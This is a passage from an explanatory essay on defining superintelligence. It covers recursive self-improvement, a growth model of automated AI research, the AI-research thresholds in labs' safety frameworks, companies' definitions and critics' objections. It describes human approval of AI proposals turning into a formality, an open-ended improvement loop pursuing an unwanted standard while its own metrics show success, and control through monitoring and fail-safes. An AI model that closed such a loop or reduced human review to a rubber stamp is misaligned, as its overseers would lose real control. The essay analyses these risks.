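Only the last row meets the self-improvement criterion, but even there, what counts as self-improvement is hard to define. Conitzer describes a meeting in October 2026 at which a working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement. The members soon found that they had to clarify whether the term still applies if people perform a few of the steps, if AI does everything except obtain more hardware, or if people only approve each step that AI proposes.

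Human approval can also become a formality. Conitzer compares this with a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system labels the defendant "high-risk". If judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, researchers will find it hard to overrule a superhuman system that argues for a design they don't fully understand. The laboratory would have records of human direction at every step, even though AI was making all the decisions.

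Chen and colleagues classify systems by who checks each improvement rather than who does the work. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews every change, even if AI does 99% of the work. With a "human on the loop", an automatic signal such as a software test determines whether a change is an improvement, while people audit the outcomes and control what gets deployed. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the research in the survey has a human on the loop.

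*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole development process, including people, and defines "operational closure" as the fraction of AI's potential contribution to research that carries through to later development. Closure can be high with many people involved if they evaluate and integrate the AI's work efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous system whose proposals keep failing their tests. Removing people therefore doesn't by itself make improvements compound, and an organisation that kept its best researchers might improve its AI faster than one that automated everything too early.

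### What the loop improves

None of the three degrees of self-improvement requires a program to edit its own code, although the phrase suggests it. In an ordinary AI laboratory, one model can help to write the training code for the next, produce some of its training data and test the result, while the old model stays unchanged. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes a roadmap of this kind, in which models power an "AI Scientist", a system for automated research, that builds better models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise allows the improvement loop to run through a mixture of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers.

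Zhang and colleagues set a stricter condition for complete autonomy. They argue that a system can fully redesign itself only if it can obtain and modify an adequate description of its own structure. For a language model on its own, that description would have to include its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and they find no evidence that current models have such access. But the condition applies to whatever unit is being improved. If that unit is a whole laboratory run by AI agents, the code repository, training data and stored parameters would supply much of the description, and no single model would need to contain it.

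Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms of self-improvement by analogy with human evolution. *Genetic* self-improvement changes the design of AI systems, including their code, training methods and chips. It corresponds to changes in human DNA, but AI can edit its designs quickly and precisely, so this mechanism may matter far more for AI than it has for people since our species appeared.

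*Memetic* self-improvement works through data and is analogous to human culture. An AI system uses computing power to produce a proof, a software tool or a solved problem, and later systems reuse the result or train on it. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself and learning from the games, while its design stayed fixed. Language models may already improve in a similar way when developers train them on the better answers that earlier models produced after long reasoning.

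*Cooperative* self-improvement comes from the division of labour. When members of a group specialise, they free up resources, which the group can use to grow and specialise further. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much this matters for AI, because today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial.

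The distinction affects what a laboratory has to monitor. Someone looking only for AI that designs new AI would miss a system that kept improving by generating its own training data while its design stayed the same.

### A model of the closed loop

Whether a closed loop would run away depends on how quickly research gets harder. A simple model adapted from economics makes the condition precise. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. Let *C* be cumulative research effort, the total amount of work that has gone into improving the software so far. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of *C*. With suitable units,

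$$A = C^r$$

Doubling cumulative research makes the software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the workforce is proportional to *A*. Cumulative research therefore grows at a rate proportional to *A*:

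$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kA$$

Here *k* is a constant that depends on the number of chips. For *A* to double, *C* has to grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/*r*. Each doubling of *A* therefore takes that many times as much new research as the one before, but it also has twice the workforce. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the factor by which the doubling time changes:

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{-(r-1)/r}$$

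With *r* = 2, each doubling requires about 1.41 times as much research as the one before, so twice as many researchers finish it in about 71% of the time. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling requires about 2.7 times as much research as the one before, so twice as many researchers take 35% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | First three doublings, in months | Time until software is 32 times as efficient |
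|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12, 34, 96 | 98 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22 | 10 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 4 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 2 years 10 months |
| 3.6 | 12, 7.3, 4.4 | 2 years 4 months |

Growth is exponential at *r* = 1, accelerates above 1 and slows down below 1, although AI is doing all the research in every row. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* compares this with human history. Over the long run, doubling the number of people more than doubled output, because the extra people also thought of better ways to farm, so the next doubling of the population tended to come sooner.

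When *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. For *r* = 2, the infinite series of doublings ends near month 41, when the formula gives infinite efficiency. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Something missing from the model must take over before then, and Ord's main candidate is "generation time", the time one trip around the loop takes. With *r* = 2, the tenth doubling would take about 16 days. If AI needs two months to design, train and test a successor, it can't keep to that schedule by making one small improvement after another.

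Ord proves that a loop with a fixed minimum generation time can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the gain from each cycle. Growth could still outpace any exponential, because each new system might be a much bigger advance than the one before. A two-month cycle would therefore rule out the mathematical singularity but not an extremely fast intelligence explosion.

### Estimates of r

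Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from historical data that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. A more detailed forecast that built on it, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It gives about a 60% probability that progress would accelerate, at least initially, after AI had automated AI research. As the table shows, the outcomes across that range of *r* run from near-stagnation to a 32-fold gain in under two and a half years.

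The forecast treats the first effect of automation separately. As soon as AI takes over the research, the workforce grows enormously, and software progress jumps to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. The value of *r* determines how progress changes after that. Even with *r* below 1, a laboratory could make very rapid progress in the first year before it began to slow.

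Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) measures effort by combining inputs such as researchers and experimental computing power, each weighted by its share of spending. One of the estimates it uses for efficiency is that the computing power needed to pretrain a language model to a given standard falls by a factor of about three each year. If research effort also tripled each year, *r* would be 1. If effort only doubled, *r* would be about 1.6, and if it grew fivefold, *r* would be about 0.7. (The calculation divides the logarithms of these multiples.) A modest disagreement about how fast effort has grown can therefore change the predicted outcome from an explosion to a slowdown.

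That disagreement is hard to resolve from historical data. Software improved while companies were also rapidly increasing their computing power, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that some apparent software gains may have been possible only because of the extra chips. If so, *r* would be lower if AI had to improve itself without new chips. Existing estimates also measure how efficiently developers train models, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently the finished models run. Nobody knows whether research improves the two at similar rates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

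A single *r* may also cover two different conditions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the returns from making AI cheaper to run from the returns from making it more capable, and finds that growth accelerates only if both are high enough. On this account, a laboratory that could run ever more copies of a mediocre AI researcher might not get an intelligence explosion. The paper also notes that some of the easiest gains can't be repeated, because developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

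These problems make 1.2 a weak basis for a forecast. The estimate is useful mainly because it is so close to 1, which means the evidence doesn't show whether a fully closed loop would speed up or slow down.

### Chips, experiments and judging the results

Extra AI researchers help only if there is enough computing power for them to think of ideas and test them. Genewein and colleagues point out that even researchers running at superhuman speed have to wait for large experiments to finish. Suppose a new model takes seven months of thinking, coding and analysis, and three months of experiments and training runs. If AI reduced the seven months to nothing, development would still take three months instead of ten, so it would be at most 3.3 times as fast. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because human review of code became the bottleneck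 as its AI produced more code.

The three months might also shrink. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways around a shortage of computing power. AI researchers could learn to predict the results of big experiments from small ones, more efficient software would make each experiment use less computing power, and some advances need no experiments at all. New chips take longer to arrive because factories and laboratory equipment are limited by the speed of physical processes.

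Software efficiency may also have a ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that a software explosion starting from GPT-6, then a future model, could raise efficiency 100,000-fold, or about 17 doublings, before reaching an absolute limit. The loop could run out of improvements well before then. If it is equally likely to stop after any of those doublings, the average is about eight, or roughly a 300-fold gain. At *r* = 1.2, with the first doubling taking 12 months, those eight doublings would take about five and a half years.

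Judging the results may be a harder problem than speed. Every loop needs a way to tell whether a change was an improvement, and Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement works best where that signal is most reliable. They rank formal proof checkers highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest. In mathematics and programming, a system can generate thousands of attempts and keep the ones that pass. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their own reasoning, and revision can make their answers worse. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that a loop might halt after its first turn if the AI can't tell whether its output is any good.

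Chen and colleagues use this to distinguish two things that are both called self-improvement. In *bounded self-refinement*, a system improves against a fixed, external standard, such as a set of software tests. In *open-ended recursive self-improvement*, it also changes the standard. Almost all current research is on the bounded kind. An open-ended loop could go much further, but if it adopted a bad standard, it could progress steadily towards something nobody wanted while every internal measurement showed success.

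### Thresholds in the laboratories' safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat self-improvement as a danger to prepare for. Their safety frameworks define the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, including the ability to do AI research. The companies revise these frameworks often, so the 2025 versions show the general approach but may differ from the current rules.

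OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. A model meets this second threshold if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

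Anthropic's 2025 policy set a lower threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The next threshold was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of "effective" computing power, which counts both additional chips and better software. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also separates automation from speed. It has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at a comparable cost.

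With thresholds like these, a laboratory's staff can check whether the self-improvement criterion has been met, but they need two kinds of evidence. A test of what AI can do may give early warning, but AI that passes it could still fail to speed up the whole laboratory, because of a shortage of chips, for example. A test of speed measures the effect on the laboratory, but only after it has begun. It also can't distinguish a single jump from an explosion. If automation made development six times as fast, a laboratory could meet OpenAI's standard for several months even if *r* were 0.7 and progress had already begun to slow.

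### A route or a destination?

The main objection to the criterion is that self-improvement is a way of reaching superintelligence, so it can't also define it. Recursive's own statements support this objection, because they describe self-improvement as a path to superintelligence. Its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, calls recursive self-improvement the "fastest path to superintelligence". Richard Socher, its chief executive, calls it the "clearest path" in Amazon's announcement. Genewein and colleagues count it as only one of four paths.

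The growth model strengthens the objection. A laboratory that closed the loop completely when *r* was 0.7 would meet the pure self-improvement criterion on the first day, before its software had improved at all. Ten years later the software would be 32 times as efficient, and each further doubling would take more than four years. A reader of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in 2014 would not have pictured that. The criterion also requires a measure of capability, because "better AI" has to mean better at something.

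Supporters can reply that AI would start building better AI without people at an identifiable time, inside an organisation that could still choose to wait. Superhuman ability across nearly every domain is hard to recognise, and by the time examiners agree that a system has it, people may have lost the chance to decide whether to build it. If *r* is well above 1 and the ceiling is high, autonomous self-improvement would probably lead to that ability within a few years, and its start would matter more for practical purposes.

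That is a good reason to set a warning threshold at the point where AI can improve itself without people, as the safety frameworks do. It's a weaker reason to call that point "superintelligence", because the reply depends on values of *r* that nobody has established. Even Anthropic, which is concerned enough to want the option of a verified worldwide pause, writes that recursive improvement alone "does not suggest an immediate change" in how industry, societies or markets work. For example, a more intelligent system still couldn't find out in a week what a drug does over decades of use.

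Wu's two-part definition avoids the objection because it excludes a self-improving system that remains below human level. But it also excludes a machine that outperforms the researchers in every field and still needs human engineers to build its successor.

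## What technology companies mean when they say they are building it

Few rivals have published a definition as demanding as Alibaba's two-part one. Executives usually mention superintelligence in an open letter, a speech to shareholders or a recruitment page, where nobody expects a test of whether it has been achieved. They still answer some of the five questions about tasks, comparison class, margin, cost and method of improvement. The questions they leave out also matter, because nobody can show that a company has missed its goal if the company never defined it.

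### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's leaders describe superintelligence by comparing AI with people. In November 2026 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In January 2025 Altman had written on his blog that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood and was starting to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave an earlier and fuller account, defining superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI".

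That definition depends on what OpenAI means by AGI, which its 2018 charter describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A superintelligence must be dramatically better than that, but the three men put no figure on "dramatically". The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* pointed out that they did not specify the term further.

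They gave a more concrete description in a forecast that within ten years, AI systems might "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Skill and output are separate standards. A large enough workforce of mediocre AI systems could produce that much work without expert skill, and a single model would meet the standard of skill if it were slightly better than the specialists in most fields.

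Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also needed a threshold to determine which projects should be regulated. They wanted an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, but they gave no number for that level. They wanted companies to remain free to build weaker models without licences or audits, and warned against applying the same standards to technology "far below this bar". Their proposal required a definition of superintelligence that excluded most AI, whereas the US government now uses the word for all AI.

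Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called AGI an imprecise term burdened with science fiction and hype. By "powerful AI" he meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and repeated the description in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

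Amodei answers more of the five questions than the executives who do talk about superintelligence, and his standard is high. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of work in a year. That is fifty times the 200,000 person-years in the contest that Genewein and colleagues use to illustrate ASI, although his "most relevant fields" is narrower than their "virtually all". Ranking the companies' ambitions by how often they say "superintelligence" would therefore put Anthropic much too low.

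### Meta and Microsoft

Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's goal in July 2025 in an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" but did not define it. As evidence that it was near, he said Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and he called the improvement slow but undeniable. This evidence is weak, because AI that helps engineers tune its own software would fit the description, and in the growth model even full automation can lead to a slowdown.

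Zuckerberg was much more specific about what superintelligence would be for. Everyone would have their own to help them pursue their goals, create things and "be a better friend to those you care about". Glasses that pick up what their wearer sees and hears would become people's main computing devices. By contrast, he said, others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity to live on a "dole of its output".

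*Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'* (Goldman, 2025) describes his pitch in its headline as underwhelming given the money behind it. One reason may be that much of what Zuckerberg promised doesn't require superhuman intelligence. For example, an ordinary assistant that remembered birthdays would make some people better friends. Meta has since given its personal agent a less ambitious name, Muse, which CNA described in October 2026 as the heart of the company's AI strategy.

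Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed the US government's renaming of AI as "superintelligence" in an interview published in October 2026. He pointed out that the president had chosen the name and called it "as good a name as anything", according to Quasim (2026), in *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*.

A year earlier, Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, had given a far more specific definition in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He wrote that if AGI matches human performance at all tasks, superintelligence is when AI can "go far beyond that performance". He expected such a system to be able to learn how to learn, and therefore to keep improving. Like Good, he defined superintelligence by its superiority to humans and treated self-improvement as the likely result. This worried him because people would have to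 contain and align a system that kept improving itself "in perpetuity", and he had met nobody with a reassuring answer about how to do so.

Suleyman then said that Microsoft would instead build "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that work on particular problems, "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. He said he did not want a machine designed to beat all humans at all tasks. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the company would prioritize human control even if that meant giving up maximum capability. A system could therefore meet Microsoft's goal without meeting Suleyman's own general definition of superintelligence.

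The restriction to particular domains is also looser than it sounds. Suleyman's first example is a companion for everyone that helps people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which is about as general as an assistant can be. His energy example ranges from batteries and carbon-negative materials to fusion power. The restriction would rule out very little if Microsoft used one system for all of this, but Suleyman writes of a "series of domain specific superintelligences", which suggests a separate specialist system for each purpose.

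### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which calls superintelligence "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap" and says on its website that it is "within reach". The website does not define the term, but Sutskever came closer to a definition in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever agreed when Patel suggested that he was describing "a mind which can learn to do every single job", rather than a finished mind that could already do them all.

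He imagined a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who is eager but knows very little and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. He argued that the usual idea of AGI goes too far. If AGI means a system that can already do everything, then humans are not AGIs, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning throughout their lives.

On its first day, the system Sutskever describes would fail almost any test of existing ability. It would fail a harder version of Legg's battery of cognitive tests, for example, because it couldn't yet answer questions about medicine. An examiner would have to give it unfamiliar jobs and record how much experience it needed to reach a professional standard in each. Sutskever didn't say how little experience would be enough, so the bar may be low. A bright teenager can also learn most jobs, though not all of them in one lifetime.

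Patel proposed one way a system could go well beyond the teenager. Copies of the system could learn different jobs at the same time and merge what they had learned, until a single model could do every job in the economy. Patel called such a model functionally superintelligent "even without any sort of recursive self-improvement in software". This process would resemble the memetic self-improvement that Genewein and colleagues describe, because the system would gain knowledge without changing its design.

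Sutskever himself was unenthusiastic about self-improving AI as a goal. He thought everyone had become locked into that idea because there are fewer ideas than companies, and he preferred to aim for AI that cares about sentient life. He also expected current methods to improve for a while and then "peter out", and said that people don't yet know how to build the system that matters, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that superintelligence is "within reach".

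### SoftBank and xAI

Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has given the largest number. In 2024 he told shareholders that AI could be one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035, according to AI News (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that he was comparing AI with the most intelligent person on the planet, which is a much higher bar. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) says only that ASI will "far surpass human intelligence".

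No accepted unit exists for saying that one mind is 10,000 times as smart as another. IQ can't provide one because it only ranks people. The Legg–Hutter score does allow ratios, but it has a maximum. In the toy case with three games, an agent that earned the full reward in all of them would score 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875 on the first machine, only about one and a half times agent A's 0.575. In the full version, the weights add up to no more than 1, so an agent could be 10,000 times as intelligent as a person only if the person scored 0.0001 or less.

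Son's number is easier to interpret as an amount of work. Ten thousand copies of a human-level system could do roughly the work of 10,000 people, which is only half the size of a research field with 20,000 experts. On this reading, Son's forecast doesn't require a machine smarter than a person, but output would have to double about every six months for five years to go from ten times one person's output in 2030 to 10,000 times in 2035.

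Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has also made forecasts without describing a test. In March 2024 he predicted on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. "All humans combined" might mean the best team humanity could assemble, as in the Google DeepMind definition, or the total thinking of eight billion people. Enough AI systems of ordinary ability could exceed that total without matching the best team. Because Musk specified no tasks or margin, people can still argue about whether the 2025 prediction came true.

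### The five questions, company by company

| Company | Tasks | Compared with | Margin | Time and cost | Role of self-improvement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Most domains | Experts; a large corporation | "Dramatically" above AGI | Not stated | None | Capability, loosely |
| Meta, 2025 | Whatever the user wants | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A sign that it is near | Neither |
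| Microsoft, general definition, 2025 | All | Humans | "Far beyond" | Not stated | A likely result | Capability |
| Microsoft, humanist version, 2025 | Chosen domains | Experts, in medicine | Not stated | Not stated | Limited autonomy | Neither |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2025 | Every job, after learning it | A human learner, by implication | Not stated | Not stated | Learns at work | Capability to learn |
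| xAI, 2024 | Not stated | Any person; later, everyone combined | Any | Not stated | None | Capability, loosely |
| SoftBank, 2024 | Not stated | Humans, or the most intelligent person | 10,000 times | Not stated | None | Capability, with no unit |
| Anthropic ("powerful AI"), 2024 | Most relevant fields | Nobel Prize winners | Any | 10 to 100 times human speed | Not required | Capability |

None of the seven companies uses autonomous self-improvement as the test for superintelligence, and their statements treat it as secondary at most. Some companies do support that criterion, including Alibaba and perhaps Recursive. The seven also say almost nothing about the cost of superintelligence, although they would have to sell it.

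### Uses that need no threshold

Some gaps in the table matter less than they seem to, because a company can use the word "superintelligence" for purposes that don't require anyone to recognise one.

"Superintelligence" can name a direction of research. Medical researchers can work towards a cure for cancer without agreeing on exactly what would count as one, and Safe Superintelligence can likewise use its goal to decide what not to do. The company tells recruits that they will not be distracted by "product cycles", and Sutskever told Patel that staying out of the market would spare it the difficult trade-offs of the "rat race". This commitment is flexible, however. When Patel asked whether the company still planned to go straight to superintelligence without releasing weaker systems first, Sutskever answered "Maybe", explaining that development might take a long time and that people benefit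 from seeing powerful AI at work.

Companies can also use the word to make a promise about whom AI will serve. "Personal" and "humanist" describe a relationship between a system and people, and a company could keep or break that promise at any level of capability. Even a weak assistant would break Meta's promise if it quietly favoured advertisers. Zuckerberg wants people to direct the AI towards whatever they value, whereas Suleyman wants a companion that is "not afraid to push back in your best interests". Outsiders can check such promises on existing products by finding out who can change a system's instructions and what happens when the user's wishes conflict with the company's.

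Finally, companies can use the word as a brand. SoftBank (2025) set out to become the world's leading "ASI platform provider" while conceding that some readers might not know the term. A company can sell chips and data centres for ASI years before anyone builds it, so SoftBank doesn't need to know what would count as ASI. Nadella's remark similarly treats the word as one of several interchangeable labels.

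Microsoft uses "superintelligence" as a brand for medical work that is far from the term's definition. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (Mercer, 2026) reports that the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex simulated cases, compared with 36% for individual physicians using reference materials. Microsoft AI announced the result in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). An earlier announcement about the same system, by King and Nori (2025), had a more cautious title, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*.

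The result is impressive, but it concerns only one part of medicine. Morris and colleagues would class such a system as narrow AI, as they do AlphaFold. Microsoft also did not compare the system with teams of specialists, and a simulation can't show whether patients would recover more often. Suleyman's description of medical superintelligence requires only "expert level performance" in diagnosis, along with skilled planning and prediction in clinics, so a machine could meet it without being better than a good doctor.

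### Why the word changed in 2025

OpenAI used the term "superintelligence" in 2023, and Son and Safe Superintelligence used it in 2024. During 2025, superintelligence became the stated aim of much larger projects, and in November Suleyman wrote that everyone in AI seemed to be talking about its dawn. Technical progress explains the timing fairly well, but hiring and fundraising explain the choice of word better than the complaint that "AGI" was too vague does.

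That complaint was sincere in some cases. Sutskever argued that "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", the label for programs that could only play chess, for example, and not because it described an important end state. Amodei had objected to the term a year earlier. Both replaced it with something more specific, Sutskever with a mind that can learn any job and Amodei with a datacentre full of geniuses. OpenAI and Suleyman, however, define superintelligence as a level far above AGI, which keeps the vagueness of "AGI" and adds the vagueness of "far". Anyone who gave up "AGI" for being vague therefore had little reason to adopt "superintelligence" in this sense.

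The other explanation from inside the companies is that AGI was close, so they needed a more distant goal. Altman said roughly this in January 2025. Suleyman pointed to real progress, including models that reason through a problem before answering. He also thought AI had effectively passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with hardly any acknowledgement. This explains why the goal changed when it did, since reasoning models had appeared only a few months before Altman wrote. But it doesn't show that AGI was close by any agreed standard, and Sutskever, who had helped to build OpenAI's earlier models, thought the current approach would stall before reaching AGI.

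Evidence that the word helps with recruitment is easy to find but mostly circumstantial. Gerut (2025) reported in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg laid out his AI vision that outperformed Q2 expectations* that Zuckerberg had spent much of the previous few months building a superintelligence team, and his letter appeared at the end of that period. Suleyman closes his essay by inviting "brilliant, highly-ambitious" readers to apply for jobs. Safe Superintelligence offers applicants the chance to do their life's work. Researchers with several offers may see superintelligence as a grander project than a better chatbot.

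Safe Superintelligence is the best evidence that the goal of superintelligence attracts investment. Sutskever told Patel that the company had raised $3 billion, and when Patel asked how it would make money, he replied that the answer would "reveal itself". Investors were paying for a goal and the people pursuing it, and their decision is much easier to understand if the goal is enormous. Meta's share price is weaker evidence. It jumped on the day of Zuckerberg's letter, but Meta also reported better results than analysts had expected that day, which alone could explain the jump.

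The contract explanation applies mainly to Microsoft and OpenAI. Under their partnership, a declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI would affect Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, but superintelligence had no such legal role. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the deal had also set clear limits on what Suleyman could do after he joined Microsoft in 2024. On 28 October 2025, the two companies announced new terms that let Microsoft pursue AGI independently and required an outside panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI.

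Suleyman launched the superintelligence team nine days later, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) linked the two events. The timing is good evidence that the contract had held Microsoft back. But the new terms left Microsoft free to say it was building AGI, so they don't explain why it chose the word "superintelligence" instead. Meta was not a party to the agreement, and it had announced its own superintelligence project three months before the terms changed.

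## The case that the term should not be used at all

A company can use the word "superintelligence" in recruiting without settling what it means, but researchers and legislators need a clear definition. Some critics think the idea itself is flawed, so a better definition wouldn't help either group. Their objections are largely independent of one another. For example, the philosopher who makes the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion is willing to grant that machines can have general intelligence.

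### Is intelligence one quantity?

Calling a machine "more intelligent than humans" seems to treat intelligence as a single quantity, like height. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, argues that people don't have general intelligence. The paper criticizes the term AGI and keeps the word "superhuman", but its argument also counts against any definition of superintelligence that relies on a general level of ability.

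According to the paper, evolution made humans good at the tasks that mattered for survival. People are bad at many other tasks and don't notice, because they compare themselves with one another. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but he is much weaker than a chess program that isn't particularly hard to write.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no one has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but a superintelligent machine wouldn't have to solve every computable problem, only outperform people at the ones they care about.

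The paper also argues that specialised systems will outperform general ones, so different AIs should handle tasks as different as protein folding and doing laundry. It cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn. The Legg–Hutter score gives more weight to simple environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

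Recent experience also counts against the case for specialised systems. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) describes a physicist who spent months developing a proposal about quantum gravity with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a historian who used the same model to name the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. Goldfeder and colleagues can reply that some large models send each query to specialised internal parts, but someone who needs only one system for physics and art history still has a general system.

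The capability criterion does not require a single scale. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that people can rank minds that differ in many ways, and that separate abilities may be correlated. If a system is better than a person at everything, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. The weights matter only when the person is still better at something. Human abilities tend to rise together, so it is less common for two people to each be better at some tasks, but AI's uneven capabilities make this common between people and machines.

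Measuring *how far* ahead a system is requires a scale. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports a proposal by Altman and Brockman that depends on one. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity gives a single number, but two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in their ability to run a laboratory.

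Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This is close to Sutskever's idea of a mind that can learn every job, and it has the same weighting problem as other definitions. A system that learns chemistry in an hour and cooking in a year has no single learning speed until someone decides how much each skill counts. The paper also leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful.

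### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the word itself. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, says that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have made it harder to think clearly about advanced AI. By "normal" they mean that AI is a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, rather than a new species.

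"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's impact depends on power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In that sense, they are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain in which more capable AI systems gain more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on making sure it won't use that power against humans. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they would try to prevent capable systems from gaining power by limiting what the systems can access, monitoring them and building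 in fail-safes.

*AI is not normal technology* replies that people needed intelligence to invent the tools, and that powerful people who aren't brilliant hire people who are. So intelligence can be a cause of power without being the same thing as power, and that is enough to make it worth measuring. Doctors likewise measure blood pressure because it contributes to strokes, although many people with high blood pressure never have one.

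Narayanan and Kapoor go further, denying that AI can usefully be called more intelligent than people assisted by AI. The LessWrong essay objects that their claim is roughly true by construction, because every improvement in AI also improves the team of person and AI. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. According to the essay, the human had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person can now do little better in chess than defer to the machine. It would be more informative to measure how much the person adds, which in chess is almost nothing.

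### Are people already near the ceiling?

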